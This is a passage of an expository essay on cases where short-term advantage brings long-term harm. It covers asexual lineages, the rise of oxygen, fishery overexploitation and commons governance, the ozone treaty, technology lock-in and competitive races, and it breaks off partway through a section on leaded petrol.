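But a scattering of young asexual species is weaker evidence of early extinction than it seems. Schwander and Crespi pointed out in 2009 that if sexual species keep producing asexual lines, and lines die out at random, most asexual lines alive at any time will be young even if asexuality does no long-term harm. To show long-term harm, researchers have to show that asexual lines die out faster than comparable sexual ones, but few groups have enough cases to test that.

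Some asexual lineages also appear to be very old. Bdelloid rotifers, microscopic animals that live in ponds and damp moss, seem to have reproduced without males for tens of millions of years and have split into hundreds of species. The biologist John Maynard Smith called them an evolutionary scandal. They can survive complete drying, and Wilson and Sherman showed in 2010 that this helps them escape a deadly fungus that tolerates drying less well. Wind can then carry the dried rotifers to places free of the fungus. Moving away may give them some of the protection from parasites that other animals get from sex.

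However, the rotifers may not be wholly asexual, since Laine, Sackton and Meselson reported genetic signs of sex in one species in 2022. The soil mite *Oppiella nova* is a firmer exception. In 2021, Brandt and colleagues found that the two copies of its genome had diverged from each other, as expected under long-term asexuality. Asexuality therefore does not always shorten a lineage's life, even if it usually does.

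### The rise of oxygen

A self-fertilising lineage suffers most of the later harm itself, whereas cyanobacteria, the first microbes to release oxygen through photosynthesis, spread much of the harm they caused across the planet. Earlier photosynthetic microbes needed hydrogen, sulphide or dissolved iron, which were scarce in most places. Cyanobacteria could use water instead and gave off oxygen as waste.

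For a long time iron and volcanic gases absorbed the oxygen. Roughly 2.4 billion years ago, it began to build up in the air, a change geologists call the Great Oxidation Event. The best evidence comes from sulphur isotopes. In air with almost no oxygen, ultraviolet light produces an unusual pattern of these isotopes. Farquhar, Bao and Thiemens identified the pattern in ancient rocks in 2000, and it disappears from later ones. Poulton and colleagues argued in 2021 that oxygen rose and fell several times before it became permanent about 2.2 billion years ago. Researchers also disagree about whether cyanobacteria appeared shortly before the rise or hundreds of millions of years earlier.

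Oxygen is poisonous to many microbes that evolved without it, because its reactive forms damage enzymes that contain iron and sulphur. These microbes certainly lost habitat when oxygen levels rose, but nobody knows how many died out. Popular accounts often call this the first mass extinction, which is plausible, but there is no fossil record of it. Microbes rarely leave fossils identifiable by species, and many lineages that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud and animal guts.

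The effect on climate is also disputed. Kopp and colleagues proposed in 2005 that oxygen destroyed methane, a gas that had kept the planet warm, and so set off a glaciation that reached the tropics. But some of the ice ages of that period may have begun before oxygen rose. Hodgskiss and colleagues reported in 2019 that the total growth of photosynthetic life collapsed about 2 billion years ago, as the event ended, perhaps because nutrients ran short. If so, the event eventually harmed the cyanobacteria too.

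Cyanobacteria survived the oxygen they produced partly because they were exposed to it first. Oxygen is most concentrated inside the cell that makes it, so a cell that could not neutralise it died before it could harm others. Selection therefore favoured protective enzymes from the start. Cyanobacteria also had a long time to adapt while rocks and gases absorbed the surplus, and they depended more on light, water and carbon dioxide than on the microbes they harmed. Some still have to protect their nitrogen-fixing enzyme from the oxygen they produce, by using it at night or in sealed cells. By contrast, the acid-producing bacteria that Ratzke and colleagues grew poisoned their flask within a day, which left no time to evolve a defence.

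The cyanobacteria that released the oxygen prospered, and their relatives now live inside every plant cell that photosynthesises. Their success has lasted more than two billion years, so the advantage was hardly short-term, but it did not protect the organisms that the oxygen harmed. Some other organisms also benefited, because using oxygen to burn food yields many times more energy than fermenting it. Animals depend on that extra energy.

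### The lineages nobody can count

Lineages that fail completely are missing from a tree of living species, which creates a survivorship bias. At the rates estimated for nightshades without the barrier, lineages split at 0.79 and die out at 0.84 per unit of time. If 100 such lineages evolved for ten units of time, only about eight would have any living descendants, and those eight would average about seven species each. Someone who saw only the survivors would conclude that the typical lineage had grown sevenfold, when the total number of species had fallen by about 40%.

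The models correct for missing branches within a group, but they cannot include a group that vanished altogether. Researchers also tend to study large groups in which a trait has changed often, since small ones give too little information. If a trait once spread through a whole group and drove it extinct, that group probably appears in no dataset. The record may therefore omit such extinctions, but this is not evidence that there were many.

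Fossils record some extinctions but, as Parvinen and Dieckmann concede, rarely their causes. To attribute an extinction to an adaptation, a researcher would need to show that the adaptation spread because it benefited individuals, that species with it died out sooner, and that similar species without it survived the same conditions. Fernandes Martins and colleagues came unusually close to showing this in a 2018 study of ostracods, small crustaceans whose shells fossilise well. Males of some species have longer shells than females to make room for large sexual organs, which probably help them compete for fertilisations. Among 93 species from the late Cretaceous, those whose males invested most in these organs had extinction rates about ten times as high as those whose males invested least. This links a trait that probably helped individual males to the earlier extinction of their species,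 although researchers cannot tell from the shells why any particular species died out.

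## Environmental damage by people competing for shared resources

Fisheries provide better evidence of causes than fossils do, because fleets and governments record catches, prices and quotas. Researchers can use these records to investigate whether competition caused the damage or whether a single owner would have caused the same damage.

### Open access

Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, explained why fishermen are often poor even though the sea is rich in resources. The owner of good farmland can charge rent and limit how many people work it. Nobody owns the sea, so boats keep joining a profitable fishery until the profit is gone. Gordon attributed most of what people call depletion or overexploitation to this lack of rent.

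Suppose that a boat alone on a fishing ground would catch about 100 tonnes of fish a year, and that each boat there lowers every boat's catch by one tonne, because more boats leave fewer fish. Running a boat for a year costs as much as 20 tonnes of fish are worth. The table gives costs and profits in tonnes of fish.

| Boats | Stock, compared with no fishing | Catch per boat | Total catch | Total cost | Total profit |
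|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 60 | 2,400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50% | 50 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 60 | 40% | 40 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 20% | 20 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |

A single owner of the fishing ground would stop at 40 boats, where profit is highest. A 41st boat would catch 59 tonnes, leaving 39 after running costs equivalent to 20, but each of the other 40 boats would catch one tonne less. The total catch would rise by only 19 tonnes, which is less than the new boat costs to run. When boats are owned separately, the new boat's operator bears none of the others' loss and so adds the boat, as do the operators of the next 39. The ground ends up with 80 boats, which together catch a third less fish than 40 would.

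Open access eliminates this fishery's profit without wiping out the fish. Boats stop joining when fish become too scarce to cover their costs, which here happens when the stock falls to a fifth of its unfished size. Cheaper fishing lowers that limit, so if costs halve, boats keep joining until the stock falls to a tenth of its unfished size and profit is again zero. The stock dies out only if the last fish are still worth catching or if it cannot regrow from low numbers.

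Hardin (1968) argues in *The Tragedy of the Commons* that herdsmen who share a pasture will each keep adding animals, because the one who adds an animal keeps nearly all the proceeds while all of them share the damage from overgrazing. He concludes, "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." The herdsmen choose this behavior, whereas the greedy type in the earlier pasture model inherits it, but the gains and losses are divided in the same way.

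Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that Lloyd had made Hardin's argument in lectures in the 1830s. They also distinguish open access, where anyone may take what they like, from communal property, where a defined group shares a resource and can keep others out. Hardin's pasture is open access, but many real commons are communal property. Karpoff (2021) thinks Hardin misdiagnosed the problem by blaming free choice in a limited world, which led him to recommend coercion. Gordon and other economists had already traced the problem to missing property rights.

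### When a sole owner would exhaust the stock

Giving a fishery a single owner removes the competition but may not prevent the fish from being wiped out. In 1973 the Canadian mathematician Colin Clark showed that a sole owner may profit most by catching every fish if the stock grows more slowly than invested money.

If a fish stock worth £1 million grows 3% a year and other investments earn 6%, its owner can make more money by selling all the fish now than by preserving the stock. Catching only each year's growth would earn her £30,000 a year indefinitely, while selling the whole stock and investing the £1 million would earn £60,000 a year. At a 6% return, a permanent income of £30,000 a year is worth only £500,000 today, half of what the fish would sell for. If she left the stock alone for 20 years, it would be worth £1.8 million, while £1 million invested at 6% would grow to £3.2 million.

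Real stocks grow more slowly as they become crowded. In a standard model that ignores fishing costs, the owner fishes the stock down until the extra growth from leaving one more fish equals the interest rate *i*:

*r*(1 − 2*N*/*K*) = *i*

Here *r* is the growth rate when fish are few, *N* is the stock and *K* is its size without fishing. If *r* is 10% and *i* is 6%, she keeps 20% of the unfished stock, the same fraction that open access left in the boat example. Researchers could not tell which of the two causes had reduced the stock by surveying the fish alone. If *r* is 3%, the left side can never reach 6%, so she keeps nothing.

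Later work narrowed this result. Scarce fish cost more to find, and when Sinn (1982) restored Gordon's assumption about harvesting costs to a similar model, even a species with very low growth survived. Selling everything at once may also push the price down. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, allowed the benefit of each extra unit to vary with the size of the harvest, and found that extinction is profitable only when the initial stock is small. A rising price also favors keeping the stock, since fish that grow 3% a year and gain 3% in price earn as much as money in the bank. But Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, found that if a species cannot recover below some minimum number, and few enough remain, harvesting all of them is the most profitable choice at any interest rate.

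Impatience only partly explains this damage, though economists usually describe it that way because a high discount rate produces it. The most patient saver in the earlier market models would accept a return of about 1%, but if she can earn 6%, she too should sell the fish and reinvest the money. Her patience protects the stock only once interest rates have fallen below 3%, and a slow-growing species may be gone by then.

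The two kinds of damage need different remedies. In Gordon's model, giving one owner control of the boats, or dividing a fixed quota among the boats, removes the incentive to overfish. Removing that incentive would not have saved the blue whale, Clark's main example, from an owner who would rather have the money than living whales. Saving it would have required a ban on killing whales or a buyer who valued them alive.

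### Newfoundland cod

The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador declined twice, under different fishing arrangements. From the 1950s, factory trawlers from Europe and the Soviet Union fished international waters near the coast, where no government could limit the total catch. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to the Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), and by 1978 they had fallen to about 140,000. Gordon's model fits this decline well.

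In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles from its coast, which put most of the cod stock under one government. The stock recovered somewhat, and for much of the 1980s boats landed about 240,000 tonnes a year. Then the stock collapsed. Canada closed the fishery in July 1992, putting about 30,000 people out of work, and the spawning stock reached its lowest point in 1995.

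Competition between nations cannot be the main cause of this second collapse. Government scientists had overestimated the stock, partly because trawlers could still find dense shoals after fish had vanished elsewhere. Ministers were also slow to cut quotas that whole towns depended on. Extreme cold and the 1991 collapse of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, also contributed. According to the Secretariat's model, natural deaths peaked around 1992 to 1994, when fewer than one in ten cod aged five or older would have survived a year even without fishing. But the biologists Hutchings and Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing was enough to explain the collapse. Estimates like the Secretariat's can count unreported catches as natural deaths, so the share of each cause is still uncertain.

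Recovery has taken more than three decades. Fishing has killed less than 5% of these older cod a year since 2004, yet the commercial fishery reopened only in 2024. SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent* reports that the government set a quota of 18,000 tonnes that year, 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026. The spawning stock stood at about 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, and the Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat estimates a 70% chance that it has passed the official threshold for a healthy stock.

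"Healthy" overstates the recovery. Scientists have also lowered the threshold, so the official status has improved more than the quantity of fish. If fleets take about 64,000 tonnes a year, the stock has a 44% chance of being smaller in 2029 than in 2026, compared with 21% with no fishing. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, objected to the latest increase.

### How many fisheries are overfished

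The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) counts a stock as overfished when it is well below the size that gives the largest sustainable catch. In FAO's 2026 report, 37.6% of assessed stocks were overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The share was about 10% in 1974 and 35.5% in FAO's 2025 review. However, MSC (2026), which certifies sustainable fisheries, notes that the new report uses a different method and covers more stocks, so some of the latest rise may not be real.

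Overfished stocks account for a smaller share of the world's catch than of its fish stocks. In 2023, sustainable stocks supplied about 73% of the assessed catch by weight, because governments manage the large, productive stocks better. Manuel Barange, who heads FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that poor management is a bigger problem than illegal fishing.

Management varies widely between regions. World Fishing reports that the share of stocks fished sustainably is far above the world average in areas with effective management. FAO's 2025 figures put this share at about 93% in the Northeast Pacific and 35% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. In 2020, Hilborn and colleagues examined stocks that supply about half the world's catch and found that they were growing on average. Where management was weak, fleets caught about three times as large a fraction of the fish, and stocks were about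 half as abundant relative to their targets.

Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) tested Gordon's remedy more directly by comparing more than 11,000 fisheries, 121 of which gave each fisher a fixed, usually tradable share of the total catch. Someone who owns 1% of the catch gains when the stock grows and has no need to race others to the fish. By 2003, the fisheries with shares were about half as likely as the rest to have collapsed. Countries that can enforce such shares may also manage fisheries better in other ways, so the shares may explain only part of the difference.

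A fish stock can recover even when it crosses borders. The countries that fish Atlantic bluefin tuna cut the quota for its eastern stock to about 13,000 tonnes in 2011, and the stock recovered quickly enough for them to allow 36,000 tonnes in 2020. But few fish are as valuable as bluefin, and governments have spent much less effort on cheaper species.

### Easter Island

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, is the setting of the best-known story of a people who ruined themselves by using up a shared resource. In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond argued that rival clans felled the island's forest, partly to move ever larger statues. Without trees, the soil washed away and the islanders had no wood for fishing canoes. By his account, famine and war cut a population of perhaps 15,000 or more to a few thousand before the first Europeans arrived in 1722.

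Polynesians settled Easter Island around 1200, and by about 1650 nearly all of its millions of palms were gone. People cut and burned many of them, and the archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo argue that rats, which came with the settlers, ate the nuts and kept the palms from growing back. If so, the forest might have disappeared even if people had cut down fewer trees.

Evidence for the fall in population is much weaker. The islanders grew sweet potatoes in fields covered with stones, which sheltered the soil and kept it moist. In 2024 Davis and colleagues mapped these gardens from satellite images and found less than a fifth of the area that earlier surveys had estimated. Gardens of that size could have fed about 3,000 people, roughly the number that early European visitors reported. A limit of 3,000 would rule out a fall from 15,000, but the estimate depends on how much food came from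 the sea and from other kinds of farming.

Genetic evidence published the same year supports the same conclusion. After a severe population collapse, later generations descend from a few survivors and so share more of their DNA with each other. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950, and found signs of a small founding population followed by growth. Their simulations of a severe collapse in the 1600s did not match the real genomes. This test could have missed a milder decline.

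The population did collapse later, but outsiders caused it. Slave raiders from Peru took about 1,500 people in 1862 and 1863, and the few who returned brought smallpox. By 1877 about 110 islanders remained. Rapa Nui is therefore a poor example of a society destroyed by competition among its own members, since its people found another way to feed themselves after losing their forest.

### How communities have limited their own use

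Some communities have shared a resource for centuries without exhausting it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared many of them with others that had failed. She later shared a Nobel prize for this work.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The hay each owner could grow on private land therefore limited how many cows they could send. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine. The official thus gained from policing, unlike those in the earlier models, who made a sacrifice to police others.

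Fishers at Alanya in Turkey fought over the best fishing sites until the 1970s, when they listed every site and began drawing lots for them each September. Each boat then moved one site along every day, so all had an equal turn at the good ones. Anyone who took another crew's site would meet that crew there, so the fishers needed no separate guards.

Ostrom found eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share.

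| Feature | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Outsiders cannot take what members leave |
| Rules that suit local conditions | The limits match what the resource can bear |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | People who know the resource can correct mistakes |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Members can see that others are holding back |
| Penalties that begin small and increase | One lapse does not drive a member out |
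| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Quarrels over the rules end early |
| A government that accepts the group's right to organise | Rule-breakers cannot simply appeal over its head |
| Small groups within larger ones, for big systems | Each level handles problems of its own size |

The first feature has the same effect as the fence in the earlier pasture model, since it keeps the benefits of restraint with the people who practise it. In 2010 Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies of other communities and found the list well supported, though they suggested splitting some of its items. Whether the features cause success is less certain, because groups whose members already trust one another may find them easier to set up. Ostrom's main cases were also small, each with 50 to 15,000 users in one country.

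### The ozone layer

No country can control who uses the atmosphere, but governments have agreed to stop one kind of damage to it. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since ratified. According to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, countries have phased out 99.5% of the substances that destroy ozone.

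The ozone hole still varies greatly from year to year. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. In 2026 the hole averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributes the large 2026 hole to unusually strong polar winds. It estimates that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

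Two such different years show little about the trend. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) looked for the pattern of recovery, by season and altitude, that a fall in these chemicals should produce. They found it in satellite records and concluded with 95% confidence that natural variation could not explain it.

Full recovery of the ozone layer will be slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 international assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to close in the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The delay is partly due to a loophole in the treaty, which exempts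 ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (2026) explains that negotiators expected only 0.5% of these chemicals to leak and their production to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that emissions of these chemicals are instead rising and, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

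Some producers have also cheated. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries had declared almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that the undeclared production could have delayed recovery by about two years if most of the gas had gone into foam, which leaks slowly. Researchers detected these emissions by sampling the air, but many regions have no monitoring stations. At their meeting in November 2026, governments discussed adding stations but could not agree on how to do so.

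### Why carbon emissions are harder to limit

Some countries stood to gain from protecting the ozone layer even if they acted alone, so they did not face a tragedy of the commons. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of nearly $1.4 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer, even if no other country made cuts.

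In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared these figures with estimates for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. By those estimates, the protocol would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Estimates of climate damage have since risen and clean energy has become much cheaper, so the gap is probably narrower now. But most of the benefit from one country's carbon cuts still goes to other countries.

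CFC production was also a small industry. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, about a million tonnes a year at the peak, and the same companies could sell the substitutes. Burning fossil fuels releases about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, from nearly every industry and household. A government that limits these emissions has to change how people heat their homes, travel and make steel.

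The Montreal Protocol's design gave reluctant countries reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Poorer countries received extra time and money, and the fund that pays for this will have $695 million for 2027 to 2029. The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here* reports that governments began with limited cuts and tightened them as substitutes improved. This made early mistakes easy to correct. Trade penalties would be harder to use for carbon, because almost every product takes energy to make and countries disagree about how to count the carbon.

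In 2016, countries meeting in Kigali agreed to use the same treaty to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which many manufacturers had adopted to replace CFCs. HFCs spare the ozone layer but warm the planet. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Like carbon dioxide, HFCs warm an atmosphere that all countries share, but they come from a narrow industry with substitutes available. This suggests that the cost of switching matters more than the number of countries involved.

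## Historical evidence from technology races

CFC makers could switch to substitutes within a few years, but other technologies have stayed in use for generations despite their critics. People who warn about technology races often cite these lasting technologies, along with firms that rushed products to market and states that raced to build weapons. These histories bear on three questions: whether the first mover wins, whether an inferior technology can stay in place, and whether racing lowers quality or safety. The answers may differ, since a race can produce careless work even if the winner soon loses its lead.

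### How long pioneers keep their lead

Rushing to develop or sell a technology first may be a good long-term strategy if being first brings a large, lasting benefit, called a first-mover advantage. Studies in the 1980s seemed to find such an advantage. In the main database they used, businesses that called themselves pioneers had an average market share of about 29%, and almost half were market leaders.

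Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that these figures were too high because failed pioneers could not answer a survey and successful firms tended to forget their predecessors. In that database, 52% of businesses described themselves as pioneers, including several in the same market.

Golder and Tellis searched articles and books from the time when each product was new for the first firm to sell it, so that they would not count only survivors. The first light beer, for example, was Trommer's Red Letter, which went on sale 14 years before Miller Lite, which an earlier study had treated as the pioneer. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers.

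The study measured results for 36 product categories. Seventeen were fairly recent consumer goods. The other 19 should have favoured pioneers, because 12 came from a magazine's list of long-lasting market leaders and seven had famous pioneers.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

Pioneers that survived held an average of 19% of their markets, so leaving out those that failed would have nearly doubled the estimate of pioneers' average market share. Among products introduced after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led its market for only five years.

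The early leaders in the table are the firms that had the largest share when the market began to grow. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, and Golder and Tellis suggest that firms consider letting others explore a market first. But the comparison is biased toward late entrants, because early leaders had by definition already succeeded and the table omits late entrants that failed. Golder and Tellis cite a fairer comparison of Iowa newspapers between 1836 and 1976. In successful markets the first paper outlived the second, but across all markets the two lasted equally long.

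A pioneer may also have earned a good return before it disappeared. The Los Angeles Times (1996) quotes a critic who thought the 47% failure rate was an overestimate, because many start-ups go out of business by selling themselves at a profit.

Later work helps explain why some leads last longer than others. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998), in *Late Mover Advantage*, describe how Taster's Choice overtook Maxim in freeze-dried coffee by positioning itself better in the market, and how Gillette overtook the pioneer in razors by continuing to innovate. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reports that pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often in markets where newer technology gave later entrants a bigger advantage. They also did worse where buyers cared more about quality. An early lead is therefore likely to be shortest in fields where the technology improves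 quickly.

### How an early choice can lock in

Lock-in occurs when an early choice persists because switching has become too costly. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) showed how it can arise even when every buyer is well informed and chooses sensibly. The model depends on increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, often because engineers learn from its use.

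Suppose buyers choose between petrol and steam cars. The first petrol car sold is worth £100 to its buyer, and each sale raises the value of the next petrol car by £5. The first steam car is worth £80, but each sale raises the value of the next by £10.

| Earlier buyers | Value of petrol if all chose petrol | Value of steam if all chose steam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £80 |
| 4 | £120 | £120 |
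| 10 | £150 | £180 |
| 50 | £350 | £580 |

The first buyer chooses petrol, which makes petrol more attractive to the second, and no one ever chooses steam. If everyone had chosen steam, the first four buyers would have been a combined £50 worse off, and everyone from the sixth onwards would have been better off.

Arthur's main model adds chance by having buyers arrive in random order. Suppose half the buyers prefer petrol cars and half prefer steam. Each values their favourite at £100 and the other car at £75, and each sale adds £10 to the value of that kind of car. At first they all buy their favourite. But once petrol is three sales ahead, a petrol car is worth £5 more than a steam car even to someone who prefers steam, so everyone buys petrol from then on. The same happens in reverse if steam gets three sales ahead. Which car takes over depends only on the order in which the early buyers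 arrive, and it does so after nine buyers on average, with a 94% chance that it happens by the 21st.

When petrol is three sales ahead, a subsidy of just over £5 a car would win back the buyers who prefer steam, but twenty sales later the subsidy would have to exceed £205. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that buyers' expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

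Arthur suggests that steam cars may have lost in this way, after petrol gained a small lead between 1896 and 1898. He cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam engine could weigh about the same as a petrol engine and cost no more in fuel. That was a design study, so it is weak evidence that steam would have been better on the road.

The result in the table also depends on nobody owning the steam car. An owner could have got steam started by offering the first few buyers discounts totalling a little over £30, then recovered the money from later buyers. Like the sole owner of a fishery, the steam car's owner would bear the early cost and collect the later gain. Arthur rules this out by assuming that both technologies are open to all and that nobody can set their prices.

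Ownership does not remove every bias towards quick returns. *Disruption costs, learning by doing, and the choice of technology* (Pérez and Ponce, 2013) models a firm that must disrupt its business to adopt a better technology and can master it only by making sales. If a rival captures those sales, the firm may never catch up. It may therefore reject the better technology, or choose one with earlier returns over one worth more in total. But in the same model, a firm adopts more new technologies when it faces more competition.

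Lock-in can also end. In Arthur's model each buyer chooses once, but in *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion* buyers choose repeatedly between an old technology and a new one. The old technology can persist for a time before the new one suddenly replaces it, and the switch comes sooner if the new technology improves faster.

### The QWERTY keyboard

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the best-known example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes had arranged the keys in 1873 so the typing bars would jam less often. Manufacturers copied his layout, employers bought the machines, and typists learned to use them. In the 1930s August Dvorak designed a layout that its supporters considered much faster. Few offices bought Dvorak machines because few typists could use them, which in turn gave typists little reason to learn the layout.

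David repeated a claim that typists who switched to the Dvorak keyboard would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. He concluded that competition had pushed the industry into a standard too early. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) quotes this conclusion and disputes it.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that the QWERTY keyboard layout is inferior. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his rival layout, ran the navy trials that favoured it. In 1956, a more careful US government study found that QWERTY typists were about as fast as Dvorak typists, or faster. Few people switch to Dvorak even though anyone can now select it in a computer's settings, but switching still requires retraining.

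Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that a lasting early choice is a market failure only if people could have recognised a better option and had a feasible way to reach it. An early choice may last without doing any harm. It may also turn out worse than an alternative whose merits nobody knew at the time, which is unfortunate but was not an error.

By this standard, the keyboard is evidence that an early choice can last, but not that the choice was bad. Liebowitz and Margolis also reject the common belief that the video format VHS beat a better rival, Betamax. Betamax reached the market first, but its early tapes held only an hour, while VHS tapes held two, enough for most films.

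Their standard is demanding because it counts the cost of getting users to switch together. If that cost exceeds the gain from switching, they consider it efficient to keep the old technology. This test is sensible for someone deciding whether to switch today, but a technology can pass it and still be worse than the one people would have chosen with more time.

### Light-water reactors

In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan published a study of a more consequential choice, the one between nuclear reactor designs. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both carries away heat and slows the neutrons that sustain the reaction. In the 1950s engineers were also developing other designs, including gas-cooled reactors in Britain and France and heavy-water reactors in Canada.

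The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, largely because they could be compact and ready soon. When the American government wanted a civilian nuclear power station quickly, partly to compete with the Soviet Union for prestige, the navy's design was closest to ready. The first large American station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water stations at fixed prices and took losses on them, expecting to profit from later orders. By the time rival designs were ready to compete, the industry had much more experience with light water. France abandoned its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969.

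Cowan argued that this head start explains why light water reactors dominate, even though many experts considered other designs better. The history fits Arthur's model well, except that a military buyer with an urgent need made the crucial early choice, so chance and ordinary customers played a smaller part.

It is much less certain whether the world chose the wrong reactor. Canada's heavy-water reactors have worked well, but several of Britain's later gas-cooled stations ran years late and far over budget. Nobody knows how any of these designs would have performed with as much investment as light water received. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a later model of Cowan's in which each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about its merits. In that model, a planner might keep testing several designs for longer than private buyers would, because the knowledge would help everyone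 but a private buyer has little reason to pay for it.

### Races to publish protein structures

Haste is easier to study in science, where many teams do similar work and leave dated records. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Scientists deposit these structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that also scores the quality of each one. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores: the sharpness of the X-ray data, how well the proposed structure fits that data, and how many of the structure's angles are implausible.

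Their main sample contains 20,434 newly discovered structures. They counted a structure as part of a race if a second team had already deposited a nearly identical protein when the first team's structure became public. Because this misses races in which the second team gave up early, they also used what researchers knew before starting to estimate each protein's potential, meaning how often other scientists would be expected to cite it.

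Hill and Stein found that proteins near the top of the range of potential were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom. Teams working on the high-potential proteins took about two and a half months less to go from collecting X-ray data to depositing the structure, and their structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The gap in quality persisted when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist.

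Important proteins might simply be harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams publish few papers, so they have less reason to race.

| | University and company laboratories | Structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Structures with a published paper | 83% | 19% |
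| Structures in a race | 8% | 3% |
| Change in time, from low to high potential | About 2.5 months less | About 2 months more |
| Change in quality, from low to high potential | −0.7 standard deviations | −0.3 standard deviations |

The genomics groups finished sooner overall, partly because they seldom wrote papers, so it is more useful to compare how each kind of team changed its behaviour as a project's potential rose. If difficulty alone explained the pattern, quality should have fallen equally in both kinds of team. It fell by about 0.4 standard deviations more in the ordinary laboratories, which is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of competition's effect. They consider the estimate conservative because the genomics groups may also race a little.

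They also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined that another team was very likely working on the same project expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who imagined no such rival. The biologists who imagined a likely rival also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on that measure. Responses from more than 8,000 researchers suggest that competition has similar effects in most of the other fields surveyed, though people may not do what they say they would.

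The prize for winning doesn't have to be overwhelming to cause this. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations than the winners, so they still kept most of the credit.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality. But improving a protein structure usually means growing new crystals and repeating the experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Racing also led teams to publish some structures sooner, which can matter more than precision when a new disease is spreading.

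### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol mostly harmed people outside the industry. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault that limited their power. Companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. Alcohol also prevented knocking, but refiners needed much more of it, and General Motors could not get a comparable patent on it.

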